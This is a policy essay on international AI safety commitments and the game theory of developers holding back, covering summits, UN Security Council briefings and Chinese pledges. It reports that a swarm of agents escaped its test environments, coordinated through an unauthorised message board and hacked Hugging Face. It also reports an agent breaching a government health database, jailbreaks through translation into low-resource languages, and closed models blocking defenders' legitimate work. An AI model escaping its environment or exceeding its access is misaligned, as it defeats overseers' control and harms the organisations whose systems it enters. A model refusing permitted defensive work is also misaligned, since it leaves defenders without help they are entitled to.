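The *International AI Safety Report* helps ministers judge the science behind company policies, since they cannot be expected to read and assess a dozen of them on their own. An interim version appeared shortly before the Seoul summit, where governments resolved to support further editions. More than a hundred experts contributed to the 2026 edition under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. More than thirty countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated members of its advisory panel.

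Bengio and colleagues treat the company frameworks as evidence about how developers manage risk. They describe what twelve companies' frameworks cover, how the companies define their thresholds and what they plan to do when a model reaches one. They also review research on whether the tests and safeguards work. They find that the frameworks differ in all these respects and that evidence of their effect in practice is still limited. They make no policy recommendations, which helps explain how governments that disagree about regulation can support the same report. For a minister from a country with no frontier developer, the report may be the only account of these commitments not written by a company or a rival government.

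Experts who survey companies' published frameworks can compare the documents, but they cannot inspect a company's internal test records or establish that staff followed the policy. A company with a well-written framework will therefore look good in the comparison whether or not it follows the framework.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created its own scientific body, the forty-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. At the same time it created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, and planned the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly later appointed the panel's members over American objections, and Bengio is one of the co-chairs.

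In September 2026 the panel published a brief on an incident from that July. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, the panel described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. A company's framework sets out the safeguards it intends to have, and an incident like this one shows how some of them performed. Scientists who can study both are much better placed to tell governments how far they can rely on a company's commitments, provided that companies report their incidents.

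### New Delhi changes the subject

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026 and asked companies for different commitments. Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, companies agreed to share anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their models, so that governments can plan for changes in jobs and skills. They also agreed to strengthen testing of their models across languages, cultures and local uses. Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen joined alongside the international companies.

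| | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | New Delhi commitments (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier models | AI's economic effects and its performance across languages and cultures |
| What companies share | Safety frameworks with thresholds | Anonymised, aggregated findings on use |
| What companies test for | Severe risks | Whether models work well in more languages and settings |
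| Effect on release | No release, in the extreme case, if risk stays above the threshold | None |

People who care mainly about catastrophic risk can fairly call this a retreat. The Paris summit had already let the work on shared thresholds lapse, and a year later companies could get credit for a new summit pledge that did not mention dangerous capabilities. The new promises were also easy to make, because a company that wants customers in India has commercial reasons to test its model in Hindi and Tamil, and it studies how people use its products anyway. Summits are short, so when a subject drops off the agenda, ministers lose an annual chance to ask companies what they have done about it.

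New Delhi was the first summit to address the concerns of many other governments. None of the sixteen companies at Seoul came from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. A labour ministry in one of those regions has no frontier developer to supervise, but it needs to know whether local firms are replacing clerks with software, and only the AI companies have the data. A health ministry needs to know whether a chatbot that gives sound advice in English also does so in Hausa. Most governments have little reason to attend summits that never discuss such matters. More than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, compared with 27 for the ministerial statement at Seoul.

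Testing in more languages can also serve safety by revealing weaknesses that English tests miss. Researchers at Brown University showed in 2023 that translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu often got them past GPT-4's safeguards, which were much more reliable in English. The New Delhi text concerns performance, though, so a company could meet it in full without trying to bypass its own safeguards in any language.

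The Seoul commitments still applied after the New Delhi summit to every company that had agreed to them. Government attention declined, but only temporarily, and widening membership did not require that decline. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan were among the countries behind the September 2026 call for control, which asks for both mandatory testing and stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits.

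### Company chiefs at the Security Council

Governments asked companies for commitments at the summits, but on 23 September 2026 companies brought their own requests to the UN Security Council. France, which held the Council's rotating presidency, invited Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Bengio to brief the fifteen members. The Center on International Cooperation notes that this was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France justified the meeting by arguing that AI spreads expertise in biology, chemistry and computing that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Its case grew stronger that day, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

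Amodei cited Anthropic's practices as credentials. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told the Council the company tests every model for dangerous capabilities and publishes its risk reports. He also promised that it would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for the industry to "pace the frontier". The releases do not contradict the promises, which apply when a company recognises a threat, but the ministers in the room had to rely on the companies' word about whether they had recognised one.

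Both men argued that such promises were not enough. Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed that states proceed in steps. They would begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Next they would build systems to verify one another's commitments, and then a global alert system for serious incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control.

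The first step, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, is easy because it requires little of states. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids them to develop such weapons, and few governments would defend a right to do so with AI. But the convention has no inspection system, and the new ban would have the same gap until states took the second step, verification. That step is much harder because a government would need to learn what a model can do and how its developer uses it, and companies and states guard both closely. An alert system requires less access because the party with the information chooses to send it, so states could start with one without waiting for the rest.

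Altman concentrated on incident reporting. He called for "accurate and speedy" reporting, an agreed way to classify incidents, and secure channels through which governments, operators of power or water systems, and technical experts could warn one another about new weaknesses. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, which any such system would need. If one company reports every time an agent leaves its test environment and another reports only the times this causes damage, the more candid company will look more dangerous.

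Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, wanted more openness than secure channels would provide. He suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. He told the Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it turned to an open-weight model from China. His experience is an argument against judging safeguards only by what they stop, because a filter that cannot tell defenders from attackers also blocks defenders. He thought concentrated control of powerful AI was a greater danger than the technology's power, and he warned against letting frightening stories about AI drive decisions.

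Pakistan's foreign minister raised a related worry on behalf of countries that buy or borrow the technology. He put human judgment and control first among his priorities, but warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a reference to American limits on chip exports, or to rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones, and points out that well-funded companies could most easily meet the demands that Altman and Amodei were making. If only three firms can afford the required tests, a safety standard also limits competition to those firms. That is a reason to pay for evaluation in poorer countries and to scale the tests to a model's capability, but it does not show that the tests are unnecessary.

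The American government objected to the whole direction. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accepted international dialogue but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), he told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with new structures. This objection mattered more than the others because most leading frontier companies are American, and an international body without Washington's cooperation would have little power over them. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised exclusive technology clubs and recommended open-source models. According to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), a report for Chinese readers, Russia's representative said that states should set controls nationally and that dialogue should take place between governments. On that view, a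 company pledge would have no standing in international talks.

Britain was the most receptive to the company chiefs' warnings. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said "we cannot ignore them because they are right" and promised to use Britain's leadership of the G20 in 2027 to seek one set of global standards.

The session was a briefing and required no decision from the Council. A declaration issued in Paris in November included some of the session's proposals, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face signed it. The declaration recognises the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber and control incidents. The signatories did not commit to an international system for sharing it, and agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". The United States did not sign, although it had by then proposed a separate arrangement with China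 in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents.

### The Dumfries House Principles and the summits of 2027

King Charles III took a gentler approach in September 2026, inviting AI company leaders, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to Dumfries House in Scotland to consider jointly championing a set of principles. Confidential discussions followed, and on 4 December the king held a reception at Buckingham Palace to mark the resulting principles. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose staff contributed.

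The ten principles that Constantin counted call for AI that serves people and the environment, "prudence at the frontier", human accountability and a fair sharing of benefits and burdens. Under the principles, humans should keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). The foundation intends the principles as a statement of values against which people can judge their choices, not as a system of regulation.

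As a tool of coordination, the principles are weaker than the Seoul commitments, which at least required each company to publish a document by a certain date. No one can check whether a company has been prudent without first deciding what prudence requires. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and listed what engineers would have to add, starting with who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and how to test and monitor it. But the king's invitation brought Amazon, Google DeepMind and Nvidia into a shared statement less than a month after the Paris declaration went out without them. Broad values may have been the most such a group would agree to in under three months.

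Switzerland will host the 2027 summit in Geneva, the next in the series that began at Bletchley. The UN's Global Dialogue is due to meet in New York the same year, and G20 leaders will meet in Manchester that November. Each meeting will bring together a different set of governments, and the G20 includes both the United States and China. The signatories of the Paris declaration still have to produce their common evaluation framework, and the Geneva summit will give other governments an early chance to ask for it.

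## How a public promise can help rivals hold back

A company's signature on a summit text matters only if it changes what the company or its rivals do next, which it can do in four ways. First, rivals learn what the company intends, so they have less reason to fear losing ground by being careful. Second, outsiders gain a standard for judging the company's conduct. Third, a text that many companies sign becomes an obvious starting point for later rules. Fourth, legislators can learn from the signatories' experience which rules work. How much these effects restrain a company depends on what it would gain by racing while its rival held back.

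### Two developers who would rather hold

Suppose two developers are each about to finish a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Each can hold (delay release until its safeguards work) or race (release at once), and must choose before it knows what the other has done. The table gives invented payoffs for two versions of this situation, which differ in one number.

| What happens | Payoff in the assurance problem | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma |
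|---|---|---|
| Both developers hold | 4 | 4 |
| A developer holds while the other races | 0 | 0 |
| A developer races while the other holds | 3 | 5 |
| Both developers race | 2 | 2 |

In an assurance problem, each party would hold back if it were confident enough that the others would too. Here a developer that is certain its rival will hold does best to hold as well, because 4 is more than 3. If it is certain the rival will race, it races, because 2 is more than 0. Usually it is certain of neither. Let p be the chance, in its own estimate, that the rival holds. Holding is then worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding is best when

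4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), that is, when p ≥ 2/3.

A developer that puts the chance at one half will race, even though it would prefer that both held.

Game theorists call this the stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives a version with payoffs of 50, 40, 20 and 0, which has the same two-thirds threshold. He imagines two islands where people play it every day. On one they expect each other to be friendly and get 50 each, and on the other they expect aggression and get 20 each. Anyone on the poorer island who acted friendly alone would get nothing, so nobody gains by changing first, even though everybody would gain if they all changed together. Myerson argues that only someone the players accept as a leader can shift such expectations. A government that hosts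 a summit can try to fill that role by getting companies to announce their restraint on the same day, so that none has to go first.

### What a promise tells a rival

In the assurance problem, a promise works by raising p, the probability a developer assigns to its rival holding back. At p = 0.5, racing is worth 2.5 to the developer and holding back only 2. If the rival's promise raises p to 0.8, holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. It is then in the developer's own interest to hold back, even without a court or inspector to enforce the promise.

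The rival has to be believable, though, and a promise alone isn't enough, because a developer that secretly intends to race also has a reason to promise restraint. It gets 3 if the other developer holds back and only 2 if the other races. Preparations that a company planning to race wouldn't need are better evidence. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its own safeguards in time. Hiring on that scale costs money and rivals can notice it, but it isn't conclusive, because a company also needs security engineers for ordinary commercial reasons.

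The wording also matters. A rival knows what to expect from a developer that promises not to release a model until a named outside group has tested it. A promise to involve outsiders "as appropriate", the phrase in the Seoul commitments, is too vague to show what the developer will do, so it should barely change the rival's estimate of p.

The Open Skies Treaty let its members observe one another by flying unarmed surveillance aircraft with standard sensors over each other's territory. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite it as a way for rivals to reduce uncertainty and the risk of unintended escalation. They consider research on verifying AI agreements a promising area for rivals to cooperate on. Such research would help a developer judge p by observation, without trusting the other side's intentions.

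### When racing alone pays best

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that races alone gets 5. Racing is better whatever the rival does, because it yields 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected advantage of racing is 2 − p, so even full confidence in the rival only cuts it from 2 to 1. Both developers race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each. A bare promise doesn't change this incentive. As Myerson puts it, "Suggestions of friendship cannot be trusted!" He also warns would-be reformers that exhortation fails if people can profit by departing from the plan, which applies equally to a summit host urging restraint.

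A promise can still help if breaking it is costly. Suppose outsiders discover a breach with probability q, and the company then suffers a loss L in customers, staff, contracts or fines. Racing alone is now worth 5 − qL on average. Both developers holding is stable only if

5 − qL ≤ 4, that is, if qL ≥ 1.

If outsiders discover one breach in four, q is 0.25 and the loss L must be at least 4, as much as the developer earns when both developers hold back. The loss must be this large because three breaches in four go undetected. Outside testing can raise q, and laws and contracts can raise L.

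A public standard matters because a company that never promised to test its models cannot break its word by releasing one untested, so it has less to lose. The standard also has to be clear enough for someone to recognise a breach. If a company promises "adequate" safeguards and alone decides what that means, q is close to zero and even a very large L deters very little.

*International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) identifies three sources of such losses when no court can enforce a promise: reputation, retaliation and reciprocity. A state that breaks its word finds it harder to make the next bargain, and other states may punish it in ways that also hurt themselves, or may stop keeping their side. Reciprocity alone can sustain an agreement. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration told the Soviet Union that it would not seek ratification of SALT II, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons,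 but said it would observe the limits as long as the Soviet Union did. Both sides followed the treaty's rules on that basis for several years.

A frontier AI developer that answers a rival's breach in kind, by releasing its own model without safeguards, punishes the rival but also exposes the public to a second dangerous model. It would be better to punish the rival by taking away a government contract.

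Even a penalty large enough to sustain mutual holding can leave mutual racing stable. When qL is 1, a developer whose rival races gets 2 − 1 = 1 by racing too and 0 by holding, so neither wants to stop first. Mutual racing becomes unstable only when qL exceeds 2. When qL is between 1 and 2, holding is best if p, the probability that the rival will hold, is at least 2 − qL. A larger penalty therefore reduces how much confidence each developer needs in the other, but some is still necessary. With q at 0.25 and L at 6, each must think there is at least an even chance that the other will hold.

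That calculation assumes that a company suffers the loss L for racing even when its rival races too. Karnofsky suggests that early promises could include an escape clause, which lets a company stop complying if a developer outside the scheme is close to building more capable models. Such a clause makes signing less dangerous, but it also removes the loss for racing against a rival that is racing, so mutual racing stays stable however large L is. In the last example, the clause raises how confident each developer must be that its rival will hold back from one half to four fifths.

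Governments may have good reason not to make L as large as possible. Guzman (2003) notes that states can increase the penalty for a breach by making the agreement a formal treaty, requiring compulsory dispute resolution or setting up monitoring, yet they often leave these out. Guzman and Meyer explain these omissions by pointing out that a state's lost reputation benefits nobody, whereas damages paid by a private firm go to the injured party. If some breaches are bound to happen, a harsher penalty makes each one more wasteful, so states may rationally choose a weaker commitment. Similarly, an AI company might cross a threshold because of an honest testing error. If the penalty for that were ruinous, the company could refuse to sign or set its threshold so high that no model would ever reach it.

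Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, add that coercion may reduce parties' willingness to cooperate without it. Their evidence comes from contracts between individuals, so it gives reason to watch for this effect in the AI industry but does not prove that it would occur there.

### Settling on the same rule

Even developers who trust one another completely need to know what counts as holding back. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) by asking people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was the information booth at Grand Central Station, at noon. The booth had no special merit as a meeting place other than being a focal point, an option that parties settle on because each expects the others to do so.

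Focal points can matter even when the parties can talk. In one of Schelling's examples, a retreating army may be expected to make its stand at a river, because no other line would convince the enemy that the retreat had ended. A promise not to release a model before an outside test also draws a fairly clear line, but a company that promises only "reasonable care" can always take slightly less care than last time without visibly breaking its promise.

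The effect is real but modest in the laboratory. The American Economic Association describes an experiment in which pairs of players had 90 seconds to bargain over disks of different value. Often both claimed the best disk until one gave way just before time ran out. But in one lopsided layout, the left-hand player earned 10% more on average over 72 matches, even though that player's only advantage was psychological.

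A focal point is most useful where nobody gains by departing from it. Guzman and Meyer give the example of a non-binding memorandum under which 27 maritime authorities inspect ships for pollution and safety in the same way. Parts of AI safety could work like this. Once most developers use the same definition of an AI incident or the same format for test results, a company gains little from using its own. But if a rule delays a profitable release, a company may still want to break it, even if it recognises it as the obvious rule.

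The Seoul commitments seem to have served as a focal point. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic AI safety commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the two texts, found similar promises and sometimes identical language, and concluded that Seoul had probably inspired the Chinese version. In both, companies promise to attack their own models to find severe threats, be open about the models' capabilities and limits, and create internal structures for security. But the Chinese text does not centre on red lines and what a company would do on reaching one, which is the core of the Seoul commitments and the part most likely to stop a release. Singer suggests that this is because Beijing did not want to appear to be overregulating.

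Companies may also disagree about which rule should become the focal point. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, argue that scholars of international cooperation pay too little attention to conflicts in which every side wants a common standard but each tries to make the others do the adjusting. A strict rule on protecting model weights would change little for a company that already guards them, but it would end the business of one that publishes its weights. Each company therefore has reason to promote its own framework as the template. The framework that wins may be hard to replace, even if it is lenient, because each company will expect the others to keep using it.

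### Trying a rule before making it law

The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, whose work Shaffer and Pollack describe, judge how hard a law is by how binding it is, how precise it is, and how much power it gives a third party to interpret and apply it. The Seoul commitments are soft on all three counts. Abbott and Snidal see advantages in soft law, which is easier to negotiate, intrudes less on sovereignty and is easier to revise when the facts are uncertain. They describe it as sometimes "a way station to harder legalization" but often preferable in its own right. Agreements can harden when a broad treaty gains detail, a pact among a few states gains members, or a non-binding text leads to a binding one.

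Karnofsky's case for if-then commitments rests largely on the last of these. He wants companies to find out what works so that regulators can later require it, and his example shows how much they have to find out. In it, a model has the dangerous capability if its advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A company should not even store such a model unless it can reliably keep the advice from users and the weights from terrorists.

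Nobody can run the ideal test of that capability, in which novices would try to build and release a weapon, half of them with the model's help. Researchers could instead have novices do similar laboratory work with a harmless pathogen, though this is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat, see where novices need help, and turn the transcripts into quicker tests. Written questions about biology are the cheapest option, but they are useful mainly for ruling out models that do badly. Companies that try several of these methods can learn how well a cheap test predicts the results of an expensive one, which a legislature could not learn by debating a bill.

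In September 2024 Karnofsky imagined a year or two of voluntary experiment, followed by industry standards and audits, and then regulation based on whatever had proved practical. California moved faster and enacted Senate Bill 53 about a year later. Because the law lets developers choose their own thresholds, it made the form of the voluntary commitments binding before anyone had settled the tests. Voluntary measures had earlier led to regulation in China, where, according to Singer, recommendations and a voluntary pledge from an industry alliance in 2019 and 2020 laid the foundation for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

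Karnofsky is not neutral, since he helped METR develop the idea and, as he discloses, is married to Anthropic's president. But he acknowledges that tests can never fully rule out a dangerous capability, and that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He also expects that voluntary promises alone will not stop companies "from racing toward large commercial opportunities".

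*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a critical essay, considers what commitments people might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause development if a model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have now met or nearly met such conditions and that companies should therefore pause. One answer is that a warning sign chosen in 2020 may have turned out to be a poor guide to actual harm, and that the purpose of a trial is to correct such mistakes. The criticism still has force, because a company can just as easily get used to a danger and describe the change as learning. Outsiders have a better chance of telling which has happened if the company publishes its reasons each time it changes a threshold.

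### Which game frontier AI resembles

The prisoner's dilemma is the more familiar comparison, partly from habit. Shaffer and Pollack cite a search of legal journals that found more than 3,000 articles mentioning it and 121 mentioning the assurance game. Some studies of AI also support the comparison. A RAND study suggested that the United States and China could face a prisoner's dilemma, each pushing ahead for fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive advantage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled a single-round game between the two countries. Mutual cooperation produced the most economic growth, but the stable outcome was mutual sabotage. He also found that risks accumulating over time could create the conditions for cooperation.

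Those who see an assurance problem start from what the winner of a race would get. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay, models a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Let W be the value of winning, C the harm of a catastrophe that also destroys the winner, and r the chance that the winner's system causes one. If neither side builds, both get 0. Building alone is worth (1 − r)W − rC, which is negative when

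r > W/(W + C).

If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a developer that believes the risk is above 10% should hold back as long as its rival does. If the two are equally large, the threshold is 50%. According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about states. They argue that if superintelligence would bring decisive military power, a race to build it raises the risks of great-power war and loss of control, so states that put survival first face a "trust dilemma".

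However, W and C are matters of judgment, and the people deciding may judge them differently from the public. One reader of the essay objected that the head of a company might hope superintelligence would let him live almost indefinitely, which would greatly increase W.

Whether a developer has a selfish reason to hold back depends partly on who would suffer the harm. If it loses control of a superintelligent system, its own staff and shareholders are among the victims. But if a stranger uses its model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims will have no connection with the company, which keeps the revenue from an early release. Without heavy liability, that case looks much more like the prisoner's dilemma. Most company thresholds concern misuse of this kind, where the penalty matters more than it does in the argument about superintelligence.

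Companies have often said that they would restrain themselves if others did. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI and Anthropic addressed their 2026 appeal to "pace the frontier" to the whole industry. These statements don't show whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance problem, because in both games holding back together is better than racing (4 against 2). A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a joint slowdown, but would then be tempted to cheat on it. The models that both companies released around the time of their appeal don't settle the question either, since developers who distrust one another also race in an assurance problem. Stronger evidence of an assurance problem would be a company that held back even though it knew its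 rivals were doing so and could have overtaken them unnoticed.

Developers also face this choice with each new model, and repetition can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each developer holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. In the example, a developer that cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so holding back is worthwhile if the chance of each further round is at least one third. This works only if the rival notices the cheating before the next round. It fails if a developer expects the current race to be decisive, because it then expects no later rounds in which to be punished. A belief that superintelligence is near can therefore undermine restraint as well as encourage it.

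Developers don't know one another's payoffs either. Suppose a developer would hold if its rival did, but suspects that the rival gets 5 from racing alone and so would race regardless. The developer will hold only if p, the chance it gives to the rival holding, is at least two thirds, and p cannot exceed the chance that the rival is willing to hold at all. If the developer thinks the chance that the rival would race regardless is above one in three, no bare promise will persuade it to hold, even when both would in fact have done so. Guzman and Meyer observe that states unsure of one another's payoffs may prefer a formal treaty for this reason, even when they believe that ordinary coordination would be enough.

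## How far commitments reach across the rivalry between the United States and China

American and Chinese developers find it especially hard to assure each other that they will hold back. Their governments are competing for the lead in AI, and the United States restricts the chips that Chinese firms can buy. Singer reports that the organisers of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu.ai signed. The United States put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025, a month before the company's safety framework was due.

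Most of China's leading developers instead signed a domestic pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The first seventeen signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which has made both sets of commitments. Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 model alarmed policymakers in Washington in July 2026, was not among them.

China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. Singer argues that an idea lasts longer in Chinese politics if officials can trace it to Chinese roots. On his reading, the separate initiative was a way for China to join the international effort rather than a refusal to join it.

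### The two texts compared

The Chinese text has six commitments and the Seoul text has eight. Roman numerals in the table give the number of the commitment.

| Subject | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Chinese commitments (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Across the model's life cycle, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training (I) | Risk management throughout development and deployment (I); attacks by in-house experts before each release or update (II) |
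| Thresholds | Set the level at which severe risks become intolerable and explain the choice (II) | "Proactively define realistic safety risk baselines" (I) |
| Safeguards | Describe how safeguards will keep risk below the threshold (III) | Outline how the company identifies and reduces risk (I) |
| Stopping | In the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model (IV) | No equivalent |
| Responsibility | Assign roles and sufficient resources (VI) | Name a safety leader and set up a specialist team (I) |
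| Publication | Publish a framework and report on carrying it out (VII) | Disclose safety measures and each model's capabilities, uses and limits (V) |
| Outsiders | Share details with trusted actors, including home governments, as appropriate (VII); explain what part outsiders play (VIII) | Accept oversight by "all stakeholders" (preamble) |
| Data and infrastructure | Protect unreleased weights (opening list) | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt user data, test systems for weaknesses and plan for incidents (III, IV) |
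| Open-weight release | No specific clause | "Appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" (I) |
| Deadline | Framework due by the next summit, in France | None |

The biggest differences concern thresholds and stopping. The "baseline" in the Chinese text could be a limit on how dangerous a model may become, or equally a minimum score on a test of whether the model refuses rude requests. The text doesn't tie the baseline to severe harm, commit the company to justifying it, or specify what happens if a model fails to meet it.

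Suppose two companies each find that a new model gives a novice workable instructions for making a pathogen, and neither can build a filter that stops it. A Seoul signatory that judges the risk to be above its threshold has promised not to release the model. A company that signed only the Chinese text has promised to test the model, have a process for reducing the risk and warn the public. It could do all of that and still release the model without breaking its commitments. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the Seoul signatory decides for itself whether the risk is above its threshold. But it would still have to defend that decision, and rivals or journalists could ask how it reached it.

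The Chinese text gives only weak support to Singer's view that both texts promise tests for severe threats. Its testing clause prioritizes general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Such tests can catch dangerous errors, such as misreading a prescription, but a model could pass them all and still be very good at designing weapons.

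The Chinese text is more demanding about ordinary security. Companies must check for poisoned training data, which is data planted to corrupt a model. They must also stage break-ins on their own infrastructure and have an emergency procedure that assigns responsibility and leads to improvements. The Seoul signatories left such a procedure out of their numbered commitments, but it looks more valuable now, after the agent break-ins of 2026.

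"Voluntary" also means something different in the two countries. The alliance works under the guidance of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank that announced the commitments. Singer thinks this backing gives the promises extra weight, but it only partly reassures a foreign rival. A Chinese company would find it awkward to abandon a promise that its ministry sponsored, but the promise is only as firm as the ministry's interest in it, and the ministry's main job is to help the industry grow.

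### Frontier risk enters the Chinese text

In July 2025, Chinese institutions issued a revised version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (CnAISDA, 2025), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the country's counterpart to an AI safety institute. It is a network of existing bodies, including CAICT, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its members launched it at the time of the Paris summit in February 2025.

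The revision kept the first five commitments almost word for word, including the "realistic" baselines. The sixth now covers studying how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields" and preventing abuse in high-risk scenarios. Under a new seventh, companies commit to taking part in international discussions of AI safety and sharing what they learn about identifying, assessing and reducing risks.

The 2025 version added a clause on misuse but removed the only explicit reference to loss of control. That reference was in the sixth commitment of the 2024 version, which called for companies to assess "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and in robots that run on AI. Neither version includes a promise to withhold a model.

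The revision also started a dispute about DeepSeek. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described the company as "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments. Such an absence would be worrying because DeepSeek was then China's best-known developer. The opposing view is that there was no second round. On this view, the July document set out follow-up work that companies had not yet had a chance to sign, and DeepSeek and other large firms had just published their own accounts of how they had carried out the December promises.

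The document better supports the second view. It lists no companies, and CAICT's accompanying statement names only institutions as having issued it. "Work plan" is not quite accurate either, since the text is a set of first-person promises that spells out companies' duties. Because the document lists no companies, the absence of any one company's name means little. The disclosures are better evidence of what DeepSeek was doing, although, like companies' answers to the OECD, they are self-reported. CAICT said it would go on to use disclosure, testing and verification with the signatory companies. If it publishes the test results, outsiders will learn much more from them than from a signature.

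That same week, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that did include thresholds. It sets "red lines" for intolerable risk and "yellow lines" that give early warning. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, the framework calls for suspending its development or deployment. The two organisations then assessed recent Chinese and foreign models for cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and several other dangers. Some models had crossed yellow lines, but none had crossed a red one.

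The Shanghai laboratory's model framework is much closer to the Seoul commitments than anything the seventeen companies signed. AI Frontiers reports that the laboratory ran some of its tests on Inspect, software that Britain's AI safety institute developed. Engineers in Shanghai and London can therefore repeat each other's experiments without first agreeing on policy. But the framework does not bind other developers, so Alibaba or DeepSeek could ignore its red lines without breaking a promise.

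### Chinese policy in 2026

President Xi Jinping opened the 2026 World AI Conference in July and called for measures "to forestall loss of control", as well as laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The quotations are useful, but MIRI selected encouraging ones to show that Beijing would be willing to coordinate.

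Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, is more cautious about Xi's speech in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. She knows of no earlier occasion when Xi spoke specifically of losing control over AI. But "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she does not think the speech shows that China's leaders share the worries of safety researchers abroad. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group links the change of tone to the quality of Chinese models, saying that officials could treat the dangers of frontier models as remote while China's own models lagged, but that this became harder as those models caught up.

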